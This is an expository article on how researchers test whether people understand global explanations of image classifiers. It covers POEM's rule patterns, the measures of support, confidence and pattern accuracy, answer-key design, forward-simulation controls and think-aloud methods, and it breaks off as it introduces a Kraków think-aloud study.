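# Testing whether people understand global explanations of a model: think-aloud sessions, interviews and what they find

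## What a global explanation shows, and what it means to understand it

A global explanation is a summary of how a trained model behaves over a whole dataset, or over all the inputs of one class. For a model that sorts photographs of rooms, the summary might be a list of short statements such as "if sofa then living room". Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning models understandable, write such summaries because nobody can read the numerical weights that make up the model. But people may not understand the summaries either, so researchers have to test this by showing people the statements, asking questions, and comparing the answers with what the model does. To design such a test, they need to know what would count as understanding the statements and what the statements claim, which is less obvious than the plain wording suggests.

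### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for a single output, such as why the model classified a photograph as "bedroom". It might be a heat map over the pixels or a short list of objects. A global explanation covers many outputs at once. In *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) associate each kind with a different reader. Someone whose photo received a label wants the reason for that label, while an auditor wants to know which patterns recur and how much of the data each one covers.

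A handful of local explanations can be a poor substitute for a global one. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) studied a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, using a method that scores each word for how far it pushed the output. In one sentence the word "memorable" scored 0.48. One would naturally expect words even more positive than "memorable" to score at least 0.48 too, but across the corpus only 3.1% of them did. To get a rule that was right about 90% of the time, they had to widen the range to anything between -0.01 and 1, which means little more than that positive words seldom count against a positive verdict.

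Global explanations come in several forms. The simplest is the rule, which has a condition and a predicted class. A decision tree arranges rules as a series of yes-or-no questions, so that each path from the first question to a final answer is one pattern. Vasu and colleagues cite TREPAN, a 1995 program that turned a trained network into a tree by querying it repeatedly. For models that work on tables of numbers, a common form is the feature-effect plot, a curve that shows how the model's average output changes as one input, such as an applicant's income, increases and the rest of the data stays the same. The plot doesn't state a condition, so the reader has to infer the pattern from the shape of the curve. Concept scores rank the visual elements that matter most for a class. The explanations in *ConEx* (2026), for instance, show the ten most influential concepts per class, each through its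 ten most typical image samples, and the reader has to name each concept.

Vasu and colleagues use logical formulas over objects. Their method blurs everything in an image except a chosen set of objects and checks whether the model's score for the class stays at or above 95% of its original value. It keeps the smallest sets that pass, then picks out the sets that account for the most images of a class. For "bedroom" the result begins with "bed" (26% of the images), "wall and bed" (25%), "wall and background" (7%) and "wall and sofa" (5%). The 25% for "wall and bed" are images in which the bed alone was not enough to hold up the score. Readers who know some logic may well be more likely to miss this than readers who know none, because in ordinary logic "bed, or else wall and bed" simplifies to "bed".

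The form of an explanation does not determine whether it is local or global. A rule is global if it is claimed to hold over many inputs. A rule can also be local: in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) rank expert-written rules made up of required, alternative and absent concepts, then use the top-ranked rule to explain one image.

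### How POEM builds its patterns

The sofa rule comes from POEM, a system that Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava (2023) built to explain convolutional neural networks. These are image classifiers made of layers of filters, each of which produces a map of where in the picture it responded. POEM's output is about as simple as global explanations get, but the process that produces it is not simple, and some of the steps change what the rule means.

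POEM first identifies which concepts the filters detect. A separate segmentation model marks the objects, object parts, materials and colours in every image. POEM then runs the images through the classifier and records where each filter's response is in the top 1% of all its responses. It compares those regions with the marked concepts using intersection over union, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Each filter is named after the concept with the largest overlap. The threshold is low, since POEM discards a match only if the overlap is under 0.04. Dadvar and colleagues concede that this step assumes one concept per filter, which later research has questioned. The label "sofa" in a POEM pattern therefore indicates a fairly loose match between a filter and a kind of object.

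Next, POEM attributes concepts to images. It counts an image as a sofa image only if the image contains a sofa, a sofa filter contributed to the prediction, and at least half of the area where that filter mattered lies on the sofa. To find which filters contributed, POEM multiplies each filter's responses by their gradients (how much the predicted class's score would change if the response changed slightly) and keeps the highest values. A photograph that clearly shows a sofa can fail the last two tests, and then the pattern does not apply to it. POEM drops concepts attributed to fewer than 1% of images, then keeps the ten that carry the most information about the predictions. The result is a table with a row for each image, containing a yes or no for each concept and the model's prediction. Dadvar and colleagues remark that each row is in effect a local explanation.

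The last step mines rules from that table with three existing algorithms. One grows a decision tree. Another, explanation tables, looks for the patterns that reveal most about how the predictions are distributed. The third, interpretable decision sets, balances brevity against how often a rule applies and how often it holds. The rules read like facts about rooms, but they describe the model, because the table's final column holds the model's predictions, not the true labels.

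Dadvar and colleagues tested POEM on two networks, one that classifies kitchens, bedrooms and living rooms and one that distinguishes coffee shops from restaurants. They compared it with their rebuilt version of an earlier system, CNN2DT, which takes its concepts from a separate collection of images. CNN2DT found "bus" in the rooms and "toilet" in the coffee shops, where some of the highlighted images showed a coffee cup. Only 63% of its concepts were relevant to the room images and 77% to the coffee shop and restaurant images, against 100% for POEM on both. The areas that mattered to the prediction also overlapped the named concept far more with POEM (on average 0.67 and 0.75, against 0.07 and 0.12). Some of this advantage comes from POEM's design, since it takes its concepts from the images it explains and discards any attribution with an overlap below one half. But POEM does remove useless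 patterns, such as those about buses in bedrooms.

Dadvar and colleagues also say that the patterns "build end user trust and assist experts with model debugging". Their evaluation had no human participants, so it provides no evidence from users for this claim. They looked through the patterns and the sample images themselves and found that they made sense, but unlike most people who will read the patterns, they knew how the system worked.

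### Support, confidence and pattern accuracy

Every POEM pattern comes with three fractions, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a model has classified 1,000 images of rooms, and the pattern is "if sofa then living room".

| | Predicted living room | Predicted another room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa attributed | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No sofa attributed | 170 | 630 | 800 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

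Of the 180 images in the first cell, 153 have the true label "living room" and 27 have some other label.

*Support* is the share of all inputs that meet the pattern's condition (200 of 1,000, or 20%). *Confidence* is the share of those inputs for which the model makes the pattern's stated prediction (180 of 200, or 90%). *Pattern accuracy* is the share of those predictions that agree with the true label (153 of 180, or 85%).

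Confidence measures how reliably the model follows the pattern, not whether its predictions are correct. A model could follow a pattern every time and be wrong every time. This confidence is also different from the probability that a classifier attaches to its own output, which people in machine learning call by the same name. The 20 sofa images that the model put in another class are exceptions to the pattern, but the model may be right about some of them, since bedrooms can have sofas. The 27 mistakes all follow the pattern, even though the model is wrong about them.

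The definitions are easy to reverse. At one point in the 2023 paper, Dadvar and colleagues describe confidence as the fraction of images that match the concepts but *not* the prediction, which would make it 10% for the sofa pattern. That must be a slip, because the same sentence says that exceptions exist when confidence is below 100%, and their evaluation uses the definition given here. If people who designed the measure can reverse its definition, a participant seeing it for the first time might too.

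Real patterns can hide the differences between measures. *POEM* (Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava, 2022), a shorter demonstration paper, reports the pattern "if bed then bedroom" with a support of 19%, a confidence of 99% and an accuracy of 99%. Because the last two figures are the same, a reader could confuse confidence with accuracy without anyone noticing.

None of the three fractions gives the share of living-room predictions that the pattern accounts for. In the invented case, that share is 180 of 350, just over half. The model also classified the other 170 images as living rooms, but without an attributed sofa. Someone who sees only the pattern and its three percentages can't work that out.

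### Asking the explanation questions

A user can manage one rule about sofas, but a faithful global explanation of a large image model might contain thousands of rules. Vasu and Mangannavar (June 2026) argue in *GLARE* that giving a user all of them defeats the purpose. Their system treats the global explanation as a database. The user types a question in ordinary English, such as what percentage of bedroom images contain both bed and wall, and a language model translates it into a database query using 24 templates. The query runs over stored local explanations of the logical kind that Vasu and colleagues produce. A second language model then puts the result into a sentence, which appears beside example images.

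The main version returned the right result for 95.2% of 500 new questions of the kinds it had trained on, but for only 35.0% of 300 questions with unfamiliar phrasing or query types. Within that second set, it got 12% of the informally worded questions right and none of the ten comparisons. When the system can't handle a question, it usually runs the closest query that it can handle, which Vasu and Mangannavar call graceful degradation. But the user then gets a fluent answer, with percentages, to a question they did not ask, and has little warning of this unless they can check the query.

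A correct answer can still mislead. When asked which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms, the system replied that sculptures "most often appear with walls (80% of the time)". Living rooms have walls more often than that, but the database holds explanations, and the figure means that the wall was among the objects that mattered to the model in 12 of 15 cases. The reply leaves this out, so someone reading it without context would take it as a claim about what living rooms contain.

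Vasu and Mangannavar conclude that this kind of querying substantially improves the accessibility and usability of global explanations. Their tests compare database results with reference results, and the training questions and standard test questions come from templates. Nobody outside the project used the system. The engineering has advanced considerably since POEM, but GLARE adds no evidence about whether people understand what they are shown.

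### Four achievements

"Understanding" covers too much to test at once. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier et al., 2023) divides it into comprehension, which is knowing that something is the case, and enabledness, which is knowing how to do or decide something. For explanation patterns, it is useful to divide understanding further into reading the pattern, knowing its scope, predicting the model's behavior from it, and explaining an error with it. The first two are roughly comprehension, prediction is enabledness, and explaining an error seems to need both.

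*Reading* the sofa pattern means being able to restate it correctly: when POEM attributes a sofa to an image, this model predicts "living room" in 90% of cases. The reader has to know that the 90% is a share of sofa images, and that the statement is about the model's label, not the room. They also have to recognise the concept, which they may not do when the explanation shows image patches without a word attached. Some user studies test only this much. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people picked the intruder out of five images, chose a further image that fitted a concept, and named concepts in a word or two. Someone could do all of these tasks perfectly for a concept like "coral" without knowing what the model does when an image contains coral.

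Knowing the *scope* of a pattern means knowing what it leaves open. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) defines a global sufficient reason for a class as a condition such that *every* input that meets it gets that class, and a global necessary reason as a condition that every input in the class meets. A sofa is neither for "living room". The model gave twenty images with a sofa a different label, so a sofa is not sufficient, and it predicted "living room" for 170 images without one, so a sofa is not necessary. The pattern is only a strong tendency for the model to predict "living room" when an image contains a sofa. A person who concludes more than that has made a scope error, which is a conclusion that the explanation does not support. The most tempting such error is probably to think that the model needs a sofa to predict "living room".

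A global explanation of one class also does not cover other classes. A sofa can count towards "bedroom" too, as in the formula of Vasu and colleagues, where "wall and sofa" covers 5% of the bedroom images. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) warns that such explanations cannot stand in for the model, because the same explanation might hold for several classes.

Causal claims are harder to judge. The 2022 paper states that the presence of a bed "results in" the prediction, which has some support because POEM checks that the relevant filter contributed. But POEM never removes the bed from the image to see whether the prediction changes, and Dadvar and colleagues leave tests that mask part of an image to future work. The pattern therefore doesn't support a natural-sounding claim such as "Without the sofa, the model would have chosen another class."

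*Predicting* the model, also called forward simulation, means naming its output for a new image. Given an image with an attributed sofa, a person who uses the pattern should answer "living room" and will be right about nine times in ten. The pattern gives no direct guidance on the other 800 images. A fuller explanation helps only as far as it matches the model. Vasu and colleagues also built an ordered list of rules that returns a class for every image. It agreed with the better-matched of their two networks on 75.69% of validation images in a dataset of scenes and 53.49% in a dataset of objects and their parts. A person who applied the list perfectly would still mispredict the network about a quarter of the time on the scenes and nearly half the time on the objects. Researchers have to allow for this limit before they attribute wrong predictions to a person's misunderstanding.

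People can also predict a model's output correctly without understanding the model. Someone who wrongly believes that the model always needs a sofa will do just as well on sofa images as someone who knows that it doesn't. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues more generally that observing and replicating a process does not necessarily imply understanding it. The paper compares this to the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing a word of the language.

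*Explaining an error* with the pattern takes the most understanding. In one of the 27 mistakes, the model classified a photograph labelled "bedroom" as a living room. "Because there was a sofa" is a reasonable first guess, since the attribution means that a sofa filter contributed, but POEM also attributed a sofa to the 153 images that the model got right, so the sofa can't be what separates the wrong ones from the right ones. The room may have a bed that looks like a sofa, or the label in the dataset may be wrong; Dadvar and colleagues raise both possibilities for their own misclassified images. A person who understands the pattern well would be able to say that it narrows down the possible causes but doesn't show which one is responsible.

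### Liking and trusting an explanation

A person can find a pattern clear, agree with it and trust the model more after seeing it without achieving any of the four. Many studies with participants measure only this kind of approval. In the survey for *FaCT* (2025), people rated 46 collections of images from 1 to 5 for how interpretable the concept was, after being told that each needed only a few seconds. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), volunteers said whether they agreed that there was a clear causal relationship between an explanation and a prediction. A volunteer can hardly know that from an image and a list of features. The study also used only images that the model had classified correctly, so nobody had to make sense of a failure.

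Even studies of this sort are uncommon. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched titles and abstracts and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 used terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, included one. The true share is surely higher, because user studies often sit in an appendix, where a search of abstracts misses them. Suh and colleagues respond that even a tenfold undercount would raise the figure only to 7%. Many of the 128 studies asked participants little more than whether the explanation seemed explainable, or whether it beat an alternative that was plainly worse.

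Approval of an explanation may be a poor measure of understanding. People like explanations that match what they already expect, but Zhou and colleagues point out that such explanations can still be incorrect, since the model may depend on something that nobody expected. "If sofa then living room" matches expectations almost perfectly, so it is easy to approve of. But someone who has worked out that 27 of those 180 predictions are wrong may have good reason to trust the model less than before.

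## Comprehension questions with known answers

People who have just read an explanation such as "if sofa then living room" can usually talk about it fluently, and an interviewer may mistake that fluency for understanding. Researchers can guard against this with an answer key, a list of questions whose correct answers they fix before the first session. They can then tell whether a participant got the pattern wrong, and how. If they instead judge each reply as it comes, their idea of a correct answer may drift towards what participants tend to say.

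### Building the key

The answers have to come from the model's measured behaviour, but it is easy to rely on common knowledge about rooms instead. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) separates three things a person might try to work out about an input X: its true label f(X), the model's output g(X), and the model error z(X), which is 1 if f(X) and g(X) differ and 0 if they agree. It sorts the measures of understanding from 32 user studies under these three headings. A question about an explanation pattern is a question about g. If the model calls a photograph of a bedroom a living room, but the key gives "bedroom" as the model's output, participants earn marks for recognising the room rather than for understanding the model.

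The researcher runs the model over a set of images and records in a table, for each image, the concepts that POEM attributes to it, the model's output and the true label. The counts in the sofa example could come from such a table. A colleague could recompute the answer to every question from the same table.

A person who applies the pattern correctly will answer "living room" even for the 20 sofa images that the model put in another class. Their prediction is then wrong, even though they read the pattern correctly. For these images, the answer key should therefore list both the class the model chose and the answer that follows from the pattern.

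### Four questions about the sofa rule

One question for each level of understanding might look like this:

| Level | Question | Correct answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | What does the 90% mean? | The model predicts "living room" for 90% of the images with an attributed sofa | 180 of 200 |
| Prediction | POEM attributes a sofa to this new image. What will the model most likely predict? | Living room | 180 of 200 |
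| Scope | "There is no sofa here, so the model won't predict 'living room'." Does this follow? | No | 170 of the 350 living-room predictions had no attributed sofa |
| Open question | "When the model predicts 'living room', the sofa matters more than any other object." True, false or cannot tell? | Cannot tell | The pattern does not compare objects |

In a live session, the participant can restate the rule in their own words, but in a written test the reading question needs wrong options. These are most useful if each one matches a particular confusion, because a wrong answer then also shows what the participant mixed up. One option could be that 90% of the model's living-room predictions have a sofa (the real figure is 180 of 350, or 51%). Another could be that 90% of the predictions that follow the rule are correct (the real figure is 85%).

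The right answer to the scope question depends heavily on its wording. If participants are asked whether "The model never predicts 'living room' without a sofa" follows from the pattern, the answer is "no", whatever the counts are. If they are asked whether the statement is true, the table of counts shows that it is false, but a participant who has seen only the pattern and its three percentages can't know this, so "cannot tell" is a better answer for them. The researcher should either ask what follows from the pattern or show the participant the counts.

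Items whose correct answer is "cannot tell" are probably the hardest to write. The statement has to be relevant enough to tempt people into a definite answer, but the explanation must not settle it on any reasonable reading. These items also have to be mixed with ones that have definite answers, because otherwise someone who ticks "cannot tell" every time gets full marks.

### Stated and unspecified information

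Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how people handle questions of this kind. They recruited 200 people in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and 79% reported negligible or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. The models used measurements such as glucose level and body mass index to predict whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. The researchers randomly assigned 99 participants to a decision tree and 101 to a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements to get a score. Both models could be explained exactly, so participants' mistakes could not be due to an inaccurate explanation.

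Each participant saw four explanations in random order. The two global explanations were the model itself, shown as a tree diagram or an equation, and a bar chart of each measurement's overall importance to the model. The two local explanations were a map of how one person's prediction would change if two of their measurements changed, and a counterfactual, a sentence giving the smallest change that would have reversed one person's result. Each explanation used a different disease and patient so that participants could not carry over what they had learned.

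Participants then marked two statements per explanation as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation", and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. One statement was about information in the explanation, and was either true or false. The other was about something the explanation didn't specify. For example, some participants shown the bar chart for the decision tree saw the true statement that the model used only three measurements and that insulin didn't affect its predictions. The unspecified statement was that a higher BMI and age would increase the predicted risk, which can't be inferred because a bar chart of importance shows how much each measurement matters but not in which direction.

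Participants answered questions about stated information correctly 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. They did much worse on unspecified information, where the counterfactual was best at 39% and the other three were significantly lower. The published regression coefficients imply roughly 27% for the model itself, 24% for the map and 20% for the bar chart. Choosing at random among the three options would give 33%. So most participants answered these items believing that the explanation had told them something, rather than guessing.

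Participants were also fairly confident in their answers, averaging 72 for stated information and 67 for unspecified information. On stated items, those who answered correctly were more confident than those who got it wrong. On unspecified items, those who correctly answered "cannot infer" were less confident than those who didn't, and this difference was clear for the bar chart and the model itself. Participants who scored well on stated information did no better than others on unspecified information.

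Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest are also the most misleading. That is a broad claim to base on four explanations. Each participant also judged only one statement of each kind per explanation, so some of the difference may come from the statements. Confusion could also contribute to the result. Someone baffled by an explanation may tick "cannot infer" for both statements, which is correct for the unspecified item and wrong for the stated item. A confusing explanation would then look less misleading than a clear one, even if people understood its limits no better. Xuan and colleagues did check whether unsure participants overused the option. On average, people chose it 1.88 times in eight, and less confident people only slightly more often (1.95). But this check compares participants with each other, so it doesn't show whether people chose the option more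 often for confusing explanations.

The low scores on unspecified information don't depend on that comparison, and they matter when choosing material. People are likely to add details of their own to a short, plausible rule about sofas, so an easy pattern needs at least as many "cannot tell" items as a difficult one. Researchers should also score the two kinds of item separately, since a respectable total can hide a complete failure on one of them. Asking people who tick "cannot tell" what else they would need to know helps to show whether they noticed that information was missing or were just confused.

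### Forward simulation and its traps

Prediction, or forward simulation, is the easiest level to score because accuracy is the share of answers that match what the model did. But the explanation can contribute little to a high accuracy.

People who have never seen the rule but associate sofas with living rooms will be right for 90% of the sofa images, as often as people who apply it. And when a model is usually right, people can predict its output well by naming the room they see. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, dealt with this by choosing items so that the model was right on half and wrong on half.

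For the sofa example, a balanced test could have 40 photographs and two possible answers, "living room" and "another room". The model predicted "living room" for 20 photographs and "another room" for the other 20, and it was right about ten in each group. A participant who always gives the same answer now scores 50%, and so does one who always gives the true label.

The researcher should not also balance the sofas, because if half the photographs with each output had a sofa, following the rule would do no better than random guessing, and the test could not detect any benefit from knowing it. Suppose instead that sofas appear about as often as in the original data, in ten of the 20 photographs the model labels "living room" and one of the 20 others. Someone who answers "living room" when there is a sofa and "another room" otherwise gets 10 + 19 = 29 of 40 right, or 72.5%.

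Even on balanced items, people without an explanation may score well above 50%. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of human participants. They gave the language models a task description and the class names, but no explanation or examples of the classifier's outputs. The language models still scored above 70% on several datasets. Always giving the true label would have scored 50%, so to reach 70% they must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Human participants may behave differently, but a photograph that a classifier mislabels could easily mislead a person too.

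A control group that answers the same items without seeing the explanation provides the missing baseline. The measure of interest is then the gain:

**gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it**

If the group with the sofa rule averages 29 of 40 (72.5%) and the control group averages 25 of 40 (62.5%), the rule accounts for only 10 percentage points of the first group's score.

Participants in a control group need some basis for predicting a model's outputs without an explanation. *Why Does My Model Fail?* (2019) dropped the prediction questions from its control condition because people in preliminary testing found them confusing without an explanation. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by first showing everyone 16 examples with the model's outputs. Participants predicted the outputs for new inputs, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and then repeated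 the predictions. Each person's gain was their second score minus their first. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but seeing the examples and attempting the items a second time might also help a little. A separate group that repeated both steps without explanations would show whether it does.

Hase and Bansal also tested people on different inputs from the ones explained, because some explanations give away the output. A global pattern is less likely to do this, as long as the test leaves out any images used to illustrate it. They required people to answer every item, because otherwise people would answer only where a rule applied, and a narrow rule would look better than it is. The sofa rule, for example, applies to a fifth of the images.

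With these controls in place, most of the benefit disappeared. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of local explanation on 32 students and found clear gains, of about 11 and 10 points, in only two cases. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports no gain even for linear models, which many researchers consider inherently interpretable.

The choice of items can also change the gain. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict a language model's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanation of its original answer raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. The change ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending on how Hong and Roth produced the follow-up questions. There is also little room to improve if the control group already does very well. This may have happened in *Explained anomaly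 detection in text reviews* (2023), where accuracy was high before participants saw any explanation. A reported gain is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the items.

### When the explanation is partly wrong

An explanation can also fail because it is inaccurate. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how inaccurate an explanation must be to affect forward simulation. The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve contained either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) at a random position, hidden among natural-looking bumps of similar size. A heatmap over the curve marked the region that had supposedly determined the AI's decision. It didn't show whether that region held a peak or a valley, so participants had to work out the rule themselves.

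Baer and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups of about 50. For one group, the heatmap lay exactly over the region that mattered. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that region. Participants made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. Both classes were equally common, so chance accuracy was 50%.

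| Explanation correctness | Mean accuracy on the test | Named the right rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The drop from 100% to 85% was inconclusive because the confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, presumably because people at 70% were already close to chance. Baer and colleagues take these results to suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%.

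The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, some people predicted very well and others scored near chance. With less accurate heatmaps, fewer people did well, and in the 70% and 55% groups nobody scored above 75%. Yet 37% of the group with the worst heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

The experiment had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether the poor heatmaps were useless or drew attention away from the right place. It also used local explanations. Its percentages don't carry over to patterns, because a rule with a confidence of 90% can still be a perfectly accurate report of what the model does. The closer parallel is the loose match between the word "sofa" and what the filter responds to, which can give a high-confidence pattern a misleading name.

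Researchers should therefore check an explanation before testing whether people understand it. They should look at the regions behind each concept and leave out patterns whose names fit badly, unless they want to study the effect of bad names. Without this check, they may blame participants for a fault in the material. Even accurate material doesn't guarantee understanding, as shown by the people who stayed near chance with perfect heatmaps.

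### Predicting by rote

A high score on any test of this kind may not show that people understand the model, since they might only have learned which answer goes with which cue. The results of Baer and colleagues give this objection some support. Of the 23 people who scored at least 80% with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 could name the rule afterwards. Nine named a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have understood more than they could express, since it's hard to describe a feature of an abstract curve in a sentence or two, but their accuracy alone can't show whether they did.

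Scope questions are meant to identify people who predict by rote. Someone who has only learned to answer "living room" on seeing a sofa has no reason to reject the claim that the model gives that answer only when there is a sofa. A person who believes this claim still gets 29 photographs right in the 40-photograph test.

Forcing people to predict can also hide what they know. In one of Hase and Bansal's items, the explanation was a rule that relied on the word "bittersweet" in a film review. The new version of the review replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied. A participant who realised this still had to choose "positive" or "negative". They would have needed a "cannot tell" option to show that they understood the rule's limits.

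Transfer questions test whether people can apply what they have learned to a case they haven't practised. A researcher might ask, "A second model follows the same sofa rule with a confidence of 60% and a pattern accuracy of 95%. Which model is easier to predict when there is a sofa? Which is more often right when it follows the rule?" The original model is easier to predict (90% against 60%), but the second is more often right (95% against 85%). To answer, participants have to know what the two percentages measure, since remembering that sofas go with living rooms doesn't help.

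These questions weaken the objection but don't fully answer it. A participant who has noticed that the answer to claims about importance is usually "cannot tell" can also get those items right by rote, and anyone can choose the right answer for a bad reason. Baer and colleagues suggest think-aloud protocols and follow-up interviews to find out how people reached their predictions.

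## Think-aloud sessions: hearing how people read a pattern

In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking while they work on a task. The recording can reveal how someone reached an answer, which a score can't. Suppose a participant has read "if sofa then living room", with its confidence of 90%, and has to predict the model's output for a new photograph. An invented recording might go like this:

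> "Okay, a window, a rug... there's a sofa. Sofa, living room, ninety percent. So ninety percent of living rooms have a sofa. And this one does, so... yeah. Living room."

The answer matches the key, but the participant has reversed the percentage. It is the share of sofa images that the model labels as living rooms, and they have read it as the share of living rooms that contain a sofa. More prediction questions might not expose the mistake, because someone with this reading would expect a photograph without a sofa to get another label and would usually be right. Asking how many of the model's living-room predictions had no sofa would expose it, because they would say very few when the answer is nearly half.

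A written question can reveal this confusion if the researcher included it as a wrong option, but a recording can also reveal confusions that nobody expected.

### Voicing a thought and explaining it

Much of the theory behind the method comes from the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. They assume that people can directly report only what they are attending to, which stays briefly in a short-term memory with room for a few items. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they distinguish three levels of report by how much extra work each one takes. At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person just says it, as when someone reads "ninety percent" to themselves and says it aloud. At Level 2, the person puts something else into words, such as a grey shape they have just recognised as a sofa. At Level 3, they have to pick out certain thoughts or work out something they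 weren't attending to, such as their reason for an answer.

Ericsson and Simon predict that saying a thought aloud doesn't change the thinking, and that putting a thought into words when it isn't already in them may slow people down but changes little else. Explaining a thought does change the thinking, because giving a reason makes people attend to things they would otherwise have passed over.

The experiments they review mostly fit these predictions. In a 1973 study by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while they worked out which feature distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 others worked in silence. The two groups solved about as many problems, but the people who thought aloud took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith (1962) instead required people to give a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. These people later solved a harder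 version in fewer moves and less time than people who had not given reasons. The benefit doesn't seem to have come from speaking, since a follow-up study found a similar reduction in moves when people stated their reasons silently.

In a comprehension study, asking for reasons can therefore create the understanding the researcher is trying to measure. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) cites an experiment in which students prompted to explain material to themselves remembered and understood it better than a control group. If a facilitator asks "Why ninety percent?", a participant who had skimmed over the figure may stop and work it out. The transcript then contains a correct reading that the participant might never have reached alone.

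### Speaking during the task or recalling it afterwards

Participants can speak while they work (concurrent reporting) or describe their thoughts once they have finished (retrospective reporting). Retrospective reporting doesn't disturb the task, but it depends on memory. Ericsson and Simon expect people to confuse items when they have attended to similar material repeatedly, as they would with forty photographs of rooms. A general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" makes the reports even less reliable, because people may piece together an answer from a few items they remember or describe how they think such tasks should be done.

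Retrospective reports can still be accurate if the researcher asks soon enough and about something specific. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people's descriptions of what they based their choices on accounted for more than 90% of their responses.

Concurrent reports depend much less on memory, but they have gaps. People tend to stop talking when a task becomes demanding, so the recording may go quiet just as a participant is struggling with the pattern. They also say little about steps that have become automatic. A facilitator could ask about a silence as soon as the participant has answered, but the question might change how the participant approaches the next item.

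### Whether thinking aloud alters performance

*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did the same task in silence. Thinking aloud had a correlation of −0.03 with performance, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This held after accounting for whether the task was mainly visual, which is reassuring for studies that use photographs. But participants who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked in silence. All of the procedures tended to slow people down.

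An average near zero can hide effects on particular groups. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. Thinking aloud might also make people spend more time looking at the explanation without changing how many answers they get right.

Researchers who want to study both how people think and how well they predict the model's output can have a second group answer the same items in silence. They should take response times only from that group.

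### Running a session

A session begins with practice, because most people are used to explaining themselves to a listener. Ericsson and Simon recommend warm-up tasks such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. The participant should say fragments of their thoughts, such as "carry the 2" and "one forty four", rather than explain the method. If they say "First I do the units, because that's how I learned it", the facilitator repeats the instruction to say thoughts without explaining them and gives them another problem.

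Think-aloud training varies, and *Investigating the Comparative Suitability of Traditional and Task-Specific Think Aloud Training* (2019) describes a mixture of traditional guidelines and examples taken from the task itself. Practising on a rule from an unrelated model would get participants used to talking while they read an explanation pattern. But the facilitator shouldn't comment on their interpretation of the practice rule, or participants will carry that interpretation into the real task.

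The participant then works through the patterns one at a time. People learn from the first pattern how to read the others, so the order should vary between participants. Three patterns have six possible orders, so a study with 12 participants can use each order twice. For each pattern, the prediction question should come before the scope question, because asking whether the model could predict "living room" without a sofa suggests that it might, which the participant may not have considered.

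The recording should include the screen as well as the voice, so that listeners can tell what the participant means by "this one" or "that number". The facilitator logs when each question appears and keeps the final answers on a separate sheet, so that a colleague can score them against the key without hearing how the participant reached them.

During the task, the facilitator says very little. If the participant has been silent for a set time, perhaps 15 seconds, the facilitator says "keep talking". Asking "What do you make of the 90%?" would draw attention to a number the participant may have ignored, and saying "good" would give away the answer. Participants will sometimes ask for help, for instance whether the 90% refers to sofas or living rooms. The facilitator can answer questions about the procedure, but not this one, because the researcher most wants to hear how the participant tries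 to settle it. The facilitator saves follow-up questions for an interview after the last pattern.

### The Kraków mushroom study

Between January and March 2024, researchers in Kraków held think-aloud sessions with 39 people about a model that classifies mushrooms as either edible or inedible/poisonous. *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (Bobek, Korycińska and colleagues, 2024) describes the published dataset, XAI-FUNGI. It contains all 39 transcripts in Polish, with each passage tagged by slide and question.

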